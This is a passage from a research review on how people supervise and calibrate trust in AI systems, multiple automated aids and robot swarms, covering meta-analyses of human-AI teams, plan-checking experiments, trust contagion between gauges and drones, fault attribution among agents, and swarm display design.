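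People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. People classifying bird photographs were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer.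 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who use agents for work they can't do themselves will have trouble supervising them.

However, the average loss is a weak basis for predictions about groups of agents, which mostly create things and divide the work among themselves. About 85 percent of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Only 34 came from tasks where they created something, such as text or images, and these showed a small gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Only three experiments divided a task in advance between the person and the AI. Results also varied so widely between experiments that a new one with a single AI could easily come out well above or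 below the average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and attributed part of the loss to their design. Studies typically had one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30. When studies gave explanations without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). When studies gave both, people working with AI tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No study had varied only feedback, so Berger and colleagues don't claim that it caused the difference.

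In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants got feedback, and those with AI help beat both the AI and people working alone, as Berger and colleagues would predict. But people who saw only a confidence score did as well as those who saw explanations, so explanations can't have been the reason. Feedback is harder to use with a group of agents, because a supervisor who learns that the group failed still doesn't know which agent to trust less.

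### Better understanding without better results

A person could understand an AI better and still not work better with it. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, looked for both effects in teams whose members could ask one another to take over a task. Each participant worked with two software agents instead of one, so the experiment only partly fits this section. In one simulation the team searched a ship for damage, and in the other it rescued victims from buildings. The agents answered requests by fixed rules. On the ship, for example, an agent with work of its own declined if the requester was better at the task, if the task was too far away, or if the agent was already much busier than the requester.

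Each participant did both simulations, one with agents that explained their requests and replies and one with agents that didn't. The analysis covers 36 of the 44 participants because of technical problems. Afterwards, participants predicted what the agents would do in new situations, such as whether one agent would accept a request from the other. They scored an average of 0.74 out of 1 after working with the agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with the others. They also gave more valid reasons for exchanging tasks, 7.67 per person compared with 4.67. The explanations did not help them identify which agent was best at which task.

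Schadd and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve the team's performance. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about understanding, because it consists of ratings. Participants rated the collaboration equally smooth with and without explanations, but the paper reports no completion times or counts of finished tasks for the teams with people. The teams probably had room to improve, because in a pilot with five agents and no people, agents that knew one another's skills and exchanged tasks searched the ship over 40 percent faster than agents that kept to a fixed division of work.

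The experiment is also early evidence about interacting agents, since some of the predictions were about what one agent would do when another asked it for help. Explanations helped with those predictions, but the agents followed a few fixed rules, and an agent built on a language model has no such list of rules to learn.

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, measured performance in an online game. The participant walks to one of four stations, and an agent called the fetcher has to work out which one and bring the right tool. The goal is to finish in as few steps as possible. The fetcher starts by giving each station a probability of 25 percent. Whenever the participant moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four to add up to 100 percent. After one step away from two stations, the other two rise to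 about 48 percent each. The fetcher commits to a station once its probability passes 95 percent. If several stations are tied for most likely, the fetcher moves in a direction that is useful for all of them, or waits.

One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by clicking a button, and a third never saw it. The analysis covered 279 people, who played four scenarios three times each. The groups did not differ significantly in steps, time, satisfaction or mental workload. For steps, the p-value was 0.965, so chance alone would almost always produce differences at least as large as those observed.

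The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". That claim depends on participants' written comments, which the researchers sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked. Of the people who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36 percent expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49 percent of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. The comments suggest that seeing the beliefs changed how people thought about the game, but the satisfaction scores don't indicate that they enjoyed the collaboration more.

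Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people at critical moments, though the workload ratings don't support this. Or participants may already have been able to infer much of what the fetcher believed by watching where it went. The supervisor of the password project has no similar way to infer what the coder believes about the time limit, so the same kind of display might help more there.

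### Checking an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent built on a language model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action. The study had 248 participants in four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks, three of which started with a flawed plan.

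Before the agent carried out a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the results for the 63 people who could not change anything. The trust figures are derived from the calibrated trust scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
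| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

People's trust in the plans stayed between 79 and 94 percent, even though the plans' success rates ranged from 0 to 98 percent. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required.

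The researchers expected that involving people would improve calibration, but it did not. In all four groups, about half of the judgments about plans counted as calibrated. This overall score is weaker evidence than the table, because it counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, whatever happened next. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as wrong, although the payment usually worked, and trusting the plan for Japan counted as right, although the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

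Involving people had mixed effects on the outcomes. The plan for the currency task put both exchanges into one step, so the agent made only one. People who could edit the plan sometimes noticed the problem, but they still got a correct outcome only 10 to 13 percent of the time. On the alarm task, where the plan was already good, editing lowered the success rate from about 92 percent to 78 percent. On the task about a trip to Japan, checking individual actions raised the success rate from about 5 percent to 23 percent. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47 to 56 percent and did not differ significantly. People who took part in planning found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans.

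The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. People may still trust tidy plans from newer models, and that trust could do more harm if errors become so rare that people stop looking for them.

He and colleagues studied only one agent, but the missing currency exchange is similar to the missing hour in the password project. In both cases, part of the request was lost when instructions were written at one stage of the work for the next. Most people who could read and edit the instructions failed to prevent the loss, so supervisors may also miss such losses when they read agents' messages.

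### What the design leaves out

These experiments can establish cause and effect, which is their main advantage. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* randomly assigned people to conditions and gave them the same cases and AI answers, so any reliable difference between people with and without explanations must come from the explanations. The researchers could also see exactly when people accepted a wrong answer, rather than asking them how much they relied on the AI.

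Researchers get this control by keeping the situation simple. In most of these experiments, advice comes from one source, so participants never have to decide which of several agents to check, or what it means when two of them agree. Participants usually accept or reject one answer, whereas someone supervising agents may have to judge a large piece of work and decide when to step in. Apart from the requests in the study by Schadd and colleagues, agents don't send each other messages, so participants can't learn how one agent's reliability depends on another's.

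The experiments are also short. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 and found that few examined how teams form or how they improve over the long term. They counted one person and one agent as a team, reasoning that larger teams grow out of pairs. This is reasonable for some purposes, but studies of one person and one agent can't show how agents affect one another.

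Some researchers study one person with one AI even when their tools allow more agents. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the video game Minecraft built for experiments on teamwork. Several AI agents can work beside a person in the game, but Gu and colleagues chose to focus on one.

### Findings to test on groups

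These findings are specific enough to compare with evidence from several agents:

- People can learn when an AI fails if its failures follow a simple, consistent rule based on things they can see. They learn much less when failures also occur outside the rule.
- Explanations can make people accept more of an AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.
- Better understanding of an AI need not lead to better results. The evidence for this is suggestive, since the study that showed a clear gain in understanding measured teamwork only through ratings.
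- People with AI help usually do better than people alone, but they tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task.
- Explanations may help more when people find out whether their decisions were right, though nobody has yet shown that the feedback is the cause.
- People who can inspect and edit an agent's plan often miss a plausible mistake, and they sometimes spoil a plan that was already good.

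## Experiments on trust in several automated aids at once

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, studied trust in several machines at once long before generative AI. Cars, cockpits and factories contain many automated parts, and the researchers wanted to know whether operators judge each part separately. In two studies from the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, while the other two always worked. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that people's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

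Muir and Moray ran a similar simulation in 1996 and found a limit to this separation. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) write in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their team failed to replicate the 1996 study's finding about the order in which trust develops, which is separate from its finding about how distrust spreads. It isn't obvious whether the planner, coder and reviewer would count as independent components or as functions of the same one, since they have separate jobs but may run on the same language model.

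### Two hypotheses

Later researchers turned the question into two rival hypotheses. People might judge each aid by its own record (component-specific trust) or judge all the aids as if they were one (system-wide trust). To test them, experimenters pair a perfect aid with an unreliable one. If people trust the perfect aid less than they would if it were paired with another perfect aid, their trust is at least partly system-wide. Researchers call this loss of trust the pull-down effect, or contagion.

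A simple formula covers both hypotheses and the ground between them:

trust in an aid = (1 − w) × its own reliability + w × the average reliability of all the aids

Trust is fully component-specific when w = 0 and fully system-wide when w = 1. Suppose one aid is right 100 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, for an average of 85 percent. Someone with w = 1 trusts both at 85 percent, which is too little for the good aid and too much for the bad one. Someone with w = 0.5 trusts them at 92.5 and 77.5 percent. Lopez and colleagues count any spillover as system-wide trust, so they would classify both people as having it, although the second can clearly tell the aids apart.

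### Two, four and eight gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants watch two gauges for signs of failure while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, whose advice participants could follow or ignore. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable, depending on the condition. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid independently.

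The design was open to two objections. People who are busy flying may have no attention left to monitor each aid's reliability separately, and with only two aids, the unreliable one makes up half the system. To address both, Rice and Geels (2010) dropped the tracking task and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an unreliable aid. They also varied how much information and feedback participants received about the aids. The extra information improved performance, but participants' behaviour still showed system-wide trust in almost every condition. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report the same pattern in how often people agreed with four aids that were 70 or 100 percent reliable.

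If people average the reliability of all the aids, one unreliable aid should matter less as the number of good ones grows. When the other aids are perfect, one at 70 percent lowers the average to 85 percent in a group of two, 92.5 percent in a group of four and about 96 percent in a group of eight. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark tested up to eight gauges in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), and distrust still spread from one unreliable aid to seven perfect ones. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether the effect shrank as it would if people averaged.

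The eight-gauge study also compared false alarms, where an aid reports a failure that doesn't exist, with misses, where it doesn't report a real one. These errors can affect different behaviours, namely compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance in a narrow sense (assuming that all is well when it doesn't). Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in a conference paper on the same design, report that both errors made people distrust the perfect aids too, and that false alarms did so more on both measures. A reviewer agent can make both errors, by rejecting good code or approving bad code. But its rejections go to the coder, so the supervisor may never see the false alarms, which reduced trust more in the experiment.

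System-wide trust has practical drawbacks. Lopez and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people who lose trust in reliable aids respond more slowly, spend more time checking and perform worse.

### When spreading distrust is reasonable

Rice and colleagues tested for the same effect using imagined situations instead of the laboratory task. In an online survey, 94 Americans imagined taking a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and everyone then rated their trust in five devices from −3 to +3. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. In both surveys, a failure lowered trust in devices that had not failed, such as the autopilot and the car's antilock brakes.

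Rice and colleagues consider this striking because participants had no information about how reliable the other devices were. This also makes their response easier to defend as good reasoning. A broken warning light is some evidence that the rental company doesn't look after its cars, and a driver who knows nothing else about the brakes has reason to worry about them. Participants in the gauge experiments could learn each aid's track record, so those experiments are better evidence that people pool their trust across aids when they shouldn't.

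The only predictor of whose distrust spread was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the flight survey and 18 percent in the car survey. But people answered that question after rating the devices, so their loss of trust may have influenced their answers. Age, gender, income and experience with automation did not predict whose distrust spread.

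### Feedback, appearance and voices

Several teams have tried to help people judge how far to trust each aid separately. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, gave people feedback on each component's performance. According to Lopez and colleagues, people then no longer trusted all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones. In the formula, w fell but did not reach zero. Kluck and colleagues gave participants four drones for finding targets. Half of the participants had drones that looked alike, and half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both groups.

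Lopez and colleagues thought people might need to see the components as different individuals, so they gave the components names and voices. In their experiment, 82 undergraduates used a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. On each trial, they could adjust a room's lights themselves with a slider or delegate the room to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room. The automation worked in every room for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room's automation worked 60 percent of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

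| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (began to fail) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it changed for every room, but it rose for the three rooms that still worked. This rise is the opposite of the pull-down effect, and no value of w between 0 and 1 produces it. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ross in which a reliable subsystem also seemed more trustworthy next to an unreliable one.

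They nevertheless classify the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because ratings of rooms that had not changed moved when another room began to fail. They also consider that the one-voice group may simply have become better calibrated. The three unchanged rooms had always been perfectly reliable, so ratings of 63 to 68 were more accurate than ratings of about 45. Participants had also seen little of the automation when they gave their first ratings, having delegated each room in only about four of 12 trials. More experience alone can't explain the rise, though, because the four-voice group had as many additional trials and its ratings of those rooms stayed flat. The experiment shows that the number of voices affected how failure in one room changed trust in the others, but it isn't clear that four voices led to better judgments.

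The effect on behaviour is even less certain. Lopez and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of voices on how often people delegated, though the averages followed the trust ratings. With one voice, people delegated the three working rooms about 34 percent of the time before the failures and 51 percent afterwards. With four voices, they stayed near 35 percent. Each group had only 41 people, who varied a great deal, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

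### Fighter pilots

Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why most studies before theirs had found system-wide trust. The first is that participants were often under time pressure or doing a second task, which may have forced them to treat the automation as a whole. This can't be the full explanation, because Rice and Geels removed the second task and still found system-wide trust. The second reason is that participants tended to be students with less than an hour's experience of the system. The only three studies that ran over several days, including the two by Lee and Moray, are among the few that found component-specific trust.

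Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested people with much more relevant experience. Their 2024 study in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* put 13 active and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Mator and Piper describe the task in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Each pilot flew six missions with four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the missions, one aircraft fell behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot rated the aircraft and chose one to attack a valuable ground target.

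Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that the pilots found the faulty aircraft more mentally demanding to work with, but its errors did not significantly lower their trust in the other three. Mixing two types of aircraft made no detectable difference either. Lyons told Dolan that the study was small and needed to be repeated.

With only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a pull-down effect unless it was fairly large. The study also didn't test students on the same missions. The pilots may have kept their trust specific because of their training, or because the task made it easy. A lagging aircraft is visible, the error was brief, and a controller identified the faulty aircraft if the pilot missed it. A supervisor of generative agents may get none of that help, even with years of experience in software.

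### Teams of people and artificial teammates

Participants in the gauge experiments supervised aids that did not work with one another. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) instead studied people and AIs working as a team. It compared teams of people only, two people and an AI, one person and two AIs, and AIs only as they responded to emergencies in a simulation called NeoCITIES. Mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams, but members' sense of how well their team thought together did not predict how well it performed. As with trust and reliance, members' opinions of a team may be a poor guide to its results.

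*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble et al., 2022) used the same simulation to compare all-human teams of three with teams that had one or two AI members. People trusted AI teammates less than human ones. The mixed teams benefited particularly from stating their goals and from messages about what members were doing.

People's lower trust in AI teammates may depend on team size. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared human-AI teams with all-human ones. In teams of two, people trusted an AI partner less than a human one because they saw it as less trustworthy. In teams of three, Georganta and Ulfert found no significant difference in team trust. The result from one person and one AI therefore did not appear in a slightly larger group, although a difference may still exist.

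Two further experiments involved several people as well as several machines. Chung and colleagues studied 30 teams of two people and two agents that moved blocks to a drop zone. Both agents were perfect, both worked half the time, or there was one of each. Members of teams that finished faster trusted their team more and gave more similar trust ratings, but good results may have produced the trust rather than the reverse. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs with two drones. Trust in the drones spread from one person to the other, even when a participant had experienced a drone only indirectly. Friends did not pass on significantly more trust than strangers did. People can therefore form an opinion of a machine through someone else, as the supervisor does when the planner reports that the reviewer approved the code.

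### Errors that arrive through another agent

The gauge experiments apply most directly to independent agents. Suppose the supervisor gives one request to three coders, and one of them keeps failing. The supervisor may start to doubt the other two, and separate names and voices might prevent this. That doubt would be a mistake with the gauge aids, because the experimenters built them to fail separately at preset rates, but it may be justified for coders that run on the same model.

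Component-specific trust requires knowing which component made an error, and this is harder to tell when agents interact. If a gauge's aid raises a false alarm, the error belongs to that aid. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of agents, points out that an agent may accurately pass on wrong information or may introduce an error by misreading a correct source. The agent's output is wrong either way, but only the misreading is a reason to trust that agent less.

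Suppose the code is wrong in ten jobs out of 100. In eight of them the planner left something out of the brief, and in the other two the coder made a mistake. The supervisor sees the code and the planner's short task lists, which look fine. A supervisor who keeps a careful record for each agent will score the coder at 90 percent and the planner at 100 percent, even though the planner caused four times as many failures. A perfect coder would reduce the failures from ten to eight, while a perfect planner would reduce them to two. A supervisor with system-wide trust would not have singled out the wrong agent. Giving the agents distinct voices could further encourage the supervisor to blame whichever one delivered the error.

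Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged what had caused an outcome when an AI system was split into a language model and a tool that acted for it. When the system had moderate freedom to act, participants saw the tool as more of a cause than the model, probably because the tool was closer to the outcome. When the system had little freedom, they made no significant distinction between the two. In the password project, the coder wrote the 24-hour limit into the program, so it is closer to the outcome than the planner.

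Deciding which agent was at fault requires a rule for assigning blame, even with a complete record of the messages. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for software that identifies the agent at fault, assigns blame to the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should have caught it does not, the verifier is responsible. By this rule the planner is at fault in the password project, because the reviewer had no way to notice the missing hour. If the reviewer had received the original request and still approved the code, the reviewer would be at fault, even though the planner had made the same omission. A supervisor deciding which agent to fix would probably want to know about both mistakes.

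## Studies of people supervising robot swarms and vehicle fleets

Robots in a swarm affect one another, unlike the gauge aids and voice assistants in the trust experiments. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that react to their neighbours and surroundings, so the group can search an area or choose a destination without a leader. In the first survey of the subject, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2016) wrote that researchers were only beginning to work out how people should supervise swarms.

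Swarm researchers had already needed to work out which findings about one operator and one machine held for hundreds of robots. In *Transparency*, Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019) collected the factors linked to transparency in research on human-machine systems and examined the problems that swarms would add. People cannot take in information about so many robots, and the group's emergent behaviour changes with its environment. Limited bandwidth also interferes with messages, although earlier research on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication.

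### Showing every drone or only the group

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, tested two ways of showing a swarm to its operator. One person supervised four collectives, each a group of 200 simulated drones. Like bees looking for a new nest, the drones left a central hub, searched for targets within 500 metres, and came back to recruit others to the targets they favoured. Once 30 percent of a collective favoured the same target, its drones began to commit to it, and at 50 percent the collective moved its hub there. It then made a second choice from the new position. Researchers call the task of finding the best of n options a best-of-n problem. Targets were worth between 67 and 100, and only the highest-valued target counted as a correct choice.

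The operator could assign ten more drones to a target, tell a collective to ignore a target, or order it to move to any target that already had 30 percent support. One display showed the position of every drone and used colours to show what each was doing. The other showed each collective as a rectangle with four sections, for drones that were uncommitted, favouring a target, committed or on the move. A section grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures.

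The analysis covers 28 people for each display. About once a minute, the researchers asked a question about the current situation, what it meant, or what would happen next, such as "Will support for Target 1 decrease?"

| Measure | Every drone shown | Only collectives shown |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Questions about the current situation | 59% | 92% |
| Questions about what it meant | 72% | 88% |
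| Questions about what would happen next | 65% | 90% |
| Best target chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Average value of the chosen target | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Mental demand (higher is more demanding) | 19.3 | 23.6 |

In simulations without an operator, the collectives chose the best target about 74 percent of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. Operators who saw only the collectives made the decisions faster and more accurate. Those who saw every drone also made them faster, but hardly more accurate.

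The benefit was smaller in terms of target value. The average value of the chosen target rose by less than two points, which could be due to chance, so many of the wrong choices must have been nearly as good as the right one. The researchers also compared two separate studies, at Oregon State University and Vanderbilt University, which used different software and screens, instead of assigning people to displays at random. Their tests of speed and accuracy treated 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12 of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The result for the questions doesn't have this problem, because that test compared people rather than decisions.

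However, people found the abstract display more mentally demanding and often needed the pop-up windows to find out which collective supported a target. Roundtree and colleagues judged the evidence on usability inconclusive. They suggested that people who saw every drone could work out some of the same information by watching the drones move.

Some operators kept repeating the command to ignore a target, although one command was enough. Roundtree and colleagues think the displayed support for the target may have misled them. It stayed above zero because a few drones got lost when a hub moved, never received the command and kept exploring the target. The researchers suggest showing zero as soon as the operator gives the command, which is what operators expect. This might prevent needless commands, but the display would no longer show what the drones were actually doing. A supervisor of generative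 agents may badly need to know that one of them missed an instruction.

Results from other tasks conflict. Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a swarm had to reach some places and avoid others, and people did worse with abstract displays than with displays of every robot. In two other studies, people did as well or better with abstract displays. In one of these, people had to predict a swarm's future state. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reports that they predicted its spatial properties most accurately when they saw either every robot or an ellipse around the group, and less accurately when they saw only selected leaders.

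*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* also combined the two drone displays with two sets of rules for the drones. One set let the drones reach agreement by themselves, and the other required the operator to build support for a target. No combination of display and rules was best on every measure.

These results make sense if a summary helps only when it keeps the information the decision depends on. Choosing a target depends on each target's value and how many drones favour it, which the rectangles and target icons could show. Steering around an obstacle depends on where the outermost robots are, and a count of robots leaves that out.

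### Knowing when to wait

Operators must also decide when to give a command. If a flock of robots is still turning in response to one order, a second order may arrive when some robots face the old direction and others face the new one. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term neglect benevolence for cases where a swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while to settle. They found evidence of it when people guided a swarm to find targets. Operators took advantage of it in different ways, which led to two equally successful strategies. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted the robots' positions 20 seconds ahead helped remove this effect.

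*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence and proves that it occurs in a class of linear dynamical systems. In a simple system of this kind, a swarm starts at 0 metres, is ordered to the 100-metre mark, and covers half the remaining distance every minute. The operator then decides that it should stop at 50 metres instead. Let T(t) be the total time until the swarm is within a metre of the new goal, if the operator waits t minutes before giving the new order.

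- With no wait, the swarm moves to 25 metres, then 37.5, then 43.75, and so on, so T(0) = 6 minutes.
- After a one-minute wait, the old order has already brought the swarm to 50 metres, so T(1) = 1 minute.
- After a two-minute wait, the swarm has reached 75 metres and must turn back, so T(2) = 7 minutes.

Neglect benevolence exists here because T(1) is less than T(0). Waiting too long also hurts performance, so the operator has to find the right moment. Nagavalli and colleagues wrote that people are limited in how well they can do this, and provided an algorithm that calculates the best time. A year later, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people could learn to come close to the best timing. Displays helped when they showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

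Neglect benevolence has no counterpart with a single static predictor, such as the classifiers in most experiments with one AI. The predictor's recommendation stays the same however long a person waits to accept or reject it. A swarm's next state depends on both its present state and the operator's command, so the same command can have different effects at different times. An accurate mental model of a swarm must therefore include how the swarm changes. Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues count predictability as part of transparency, alongside interpretability and explainability, in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*.

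Operators can also intervene too much. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) found that a swarm needed some human guidance in places with many obstacles and narrow passages, but that more guidance made it perform worse beyond a certain point. The right amount may depend on how good the swarm's information is. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* describes a study of a best-of-n task in which light intervention worked well when information was reliable, but heavy intervention worked best when the information was inaccurate or incomplete.

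Generative agents could have a similar problem with timing. If the supervisor changes the time limit while the coder and reviewer are exchanging versions, the coder may work from the new brief while the reviewer still checks against the old one. Waiting for them to finish could prevent this. But the mathematical results for swarms depend on known rules for how the robots converge, and nothing guarantees that language-model agents will converge on a good answer if left alone. In the password project, the coder and reviewer had settled on 24 hours, so more time would not have helped.

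### What experts ask when a swarm fails

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) surveyed 26 people with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics to find out what an explanation of a swarm should contain. The survey described a swarm of drones that looks for survivors after a hurricane, and two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stops on its way to the search area, and in the other, it misses some of the casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and wrote the questions they would ask to debug it. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories.

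| Category | Times in explanations | Times in debugging questions | Example of an explanation or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why did the swarm take this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Conditions are limiting the connection between robots |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | The casualty is out of the sensors' range |
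| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group of robots have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

Consensus came up most often in both columns. Experts wanted to know what percentage of the robots agreed, which features of a casualty they agreed on, and whether a dominant opinion was emerging. Explainable AI research usually tries to explain why a system produced a certain output. These questions are instead about agreement within the group, which can differ greatly between two swarms that produce the same output. Suppose that 101 of 200 drones favour a target and the collective moves there. The other 99 may all favour one rival target, or they may still be searching. An operator has more reason to reconsider the choice if the 99 all favour one rival.

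Agreement among a group's members is weaker evidence when they influence one another. In the drone experiment, one drone could recruit many others, so 60 drones supporting a target did not mean that all 60 had found it independently. The drones periodically reassessed the targets they favoured, which gave them a chance to correct an early mistake. The coder and the reviewer both relied on the planner's brief, so their supervisor would need to ask how many agents had seen the original request, as well as how many agreed.

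The experts named communication in 19 explanations but asked about it in only six questions. They may have been readier to blame poor communication than to investigate it, or they may have expected questions about consensus to reveal it. The survey can't settle this, because both failures were hypothetical and had no established cause. The counts also depend on the scenarios, since a swarm that stops on its way somewhere prompts questions about its route. The survey also doesn't show whether answers to the experts' questions would help an operator.

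The experts also said that reading an explanation of a swarm in an emergency may delay the operator's response, and that explanations may be out of date by the time they arrive. One expert thought it might be better to hide an explanation that no longer matched the swarm's current state. Another said that irrelevant information grows exponentially with the number of robots. That may be true of an explanation that covers every possible combination of states, but a display doesn't have to show them all. The rectangles in the drone experiment would need only four sections even if a collective had 2,000 drones.

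Naiseh and colleagues cite an experiment by Mualla and colleagues that compared no explanation, detailed explanations from every member of a swarm, and a filtered version. People preferred the filtered version, which also led to more trust and better understanding. But the filter's designer has to decide in advance what the operator won't need, and may leave out the information the operator looks for when something fails unexpectedly.

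### One planning agent as the spokesperson for a fleet

Designers can avoid some of this complexity by putting a single planning agent, which represents the whole fleet, between the person and the machines. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this arrangement with people who directed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. Its preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

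Each participant worked with three versions of the display, which followed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or suitability, and the fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports the experiment's figures used in the table, and the first row and last column are calculated from them.

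| Display | Accepted the preferred plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

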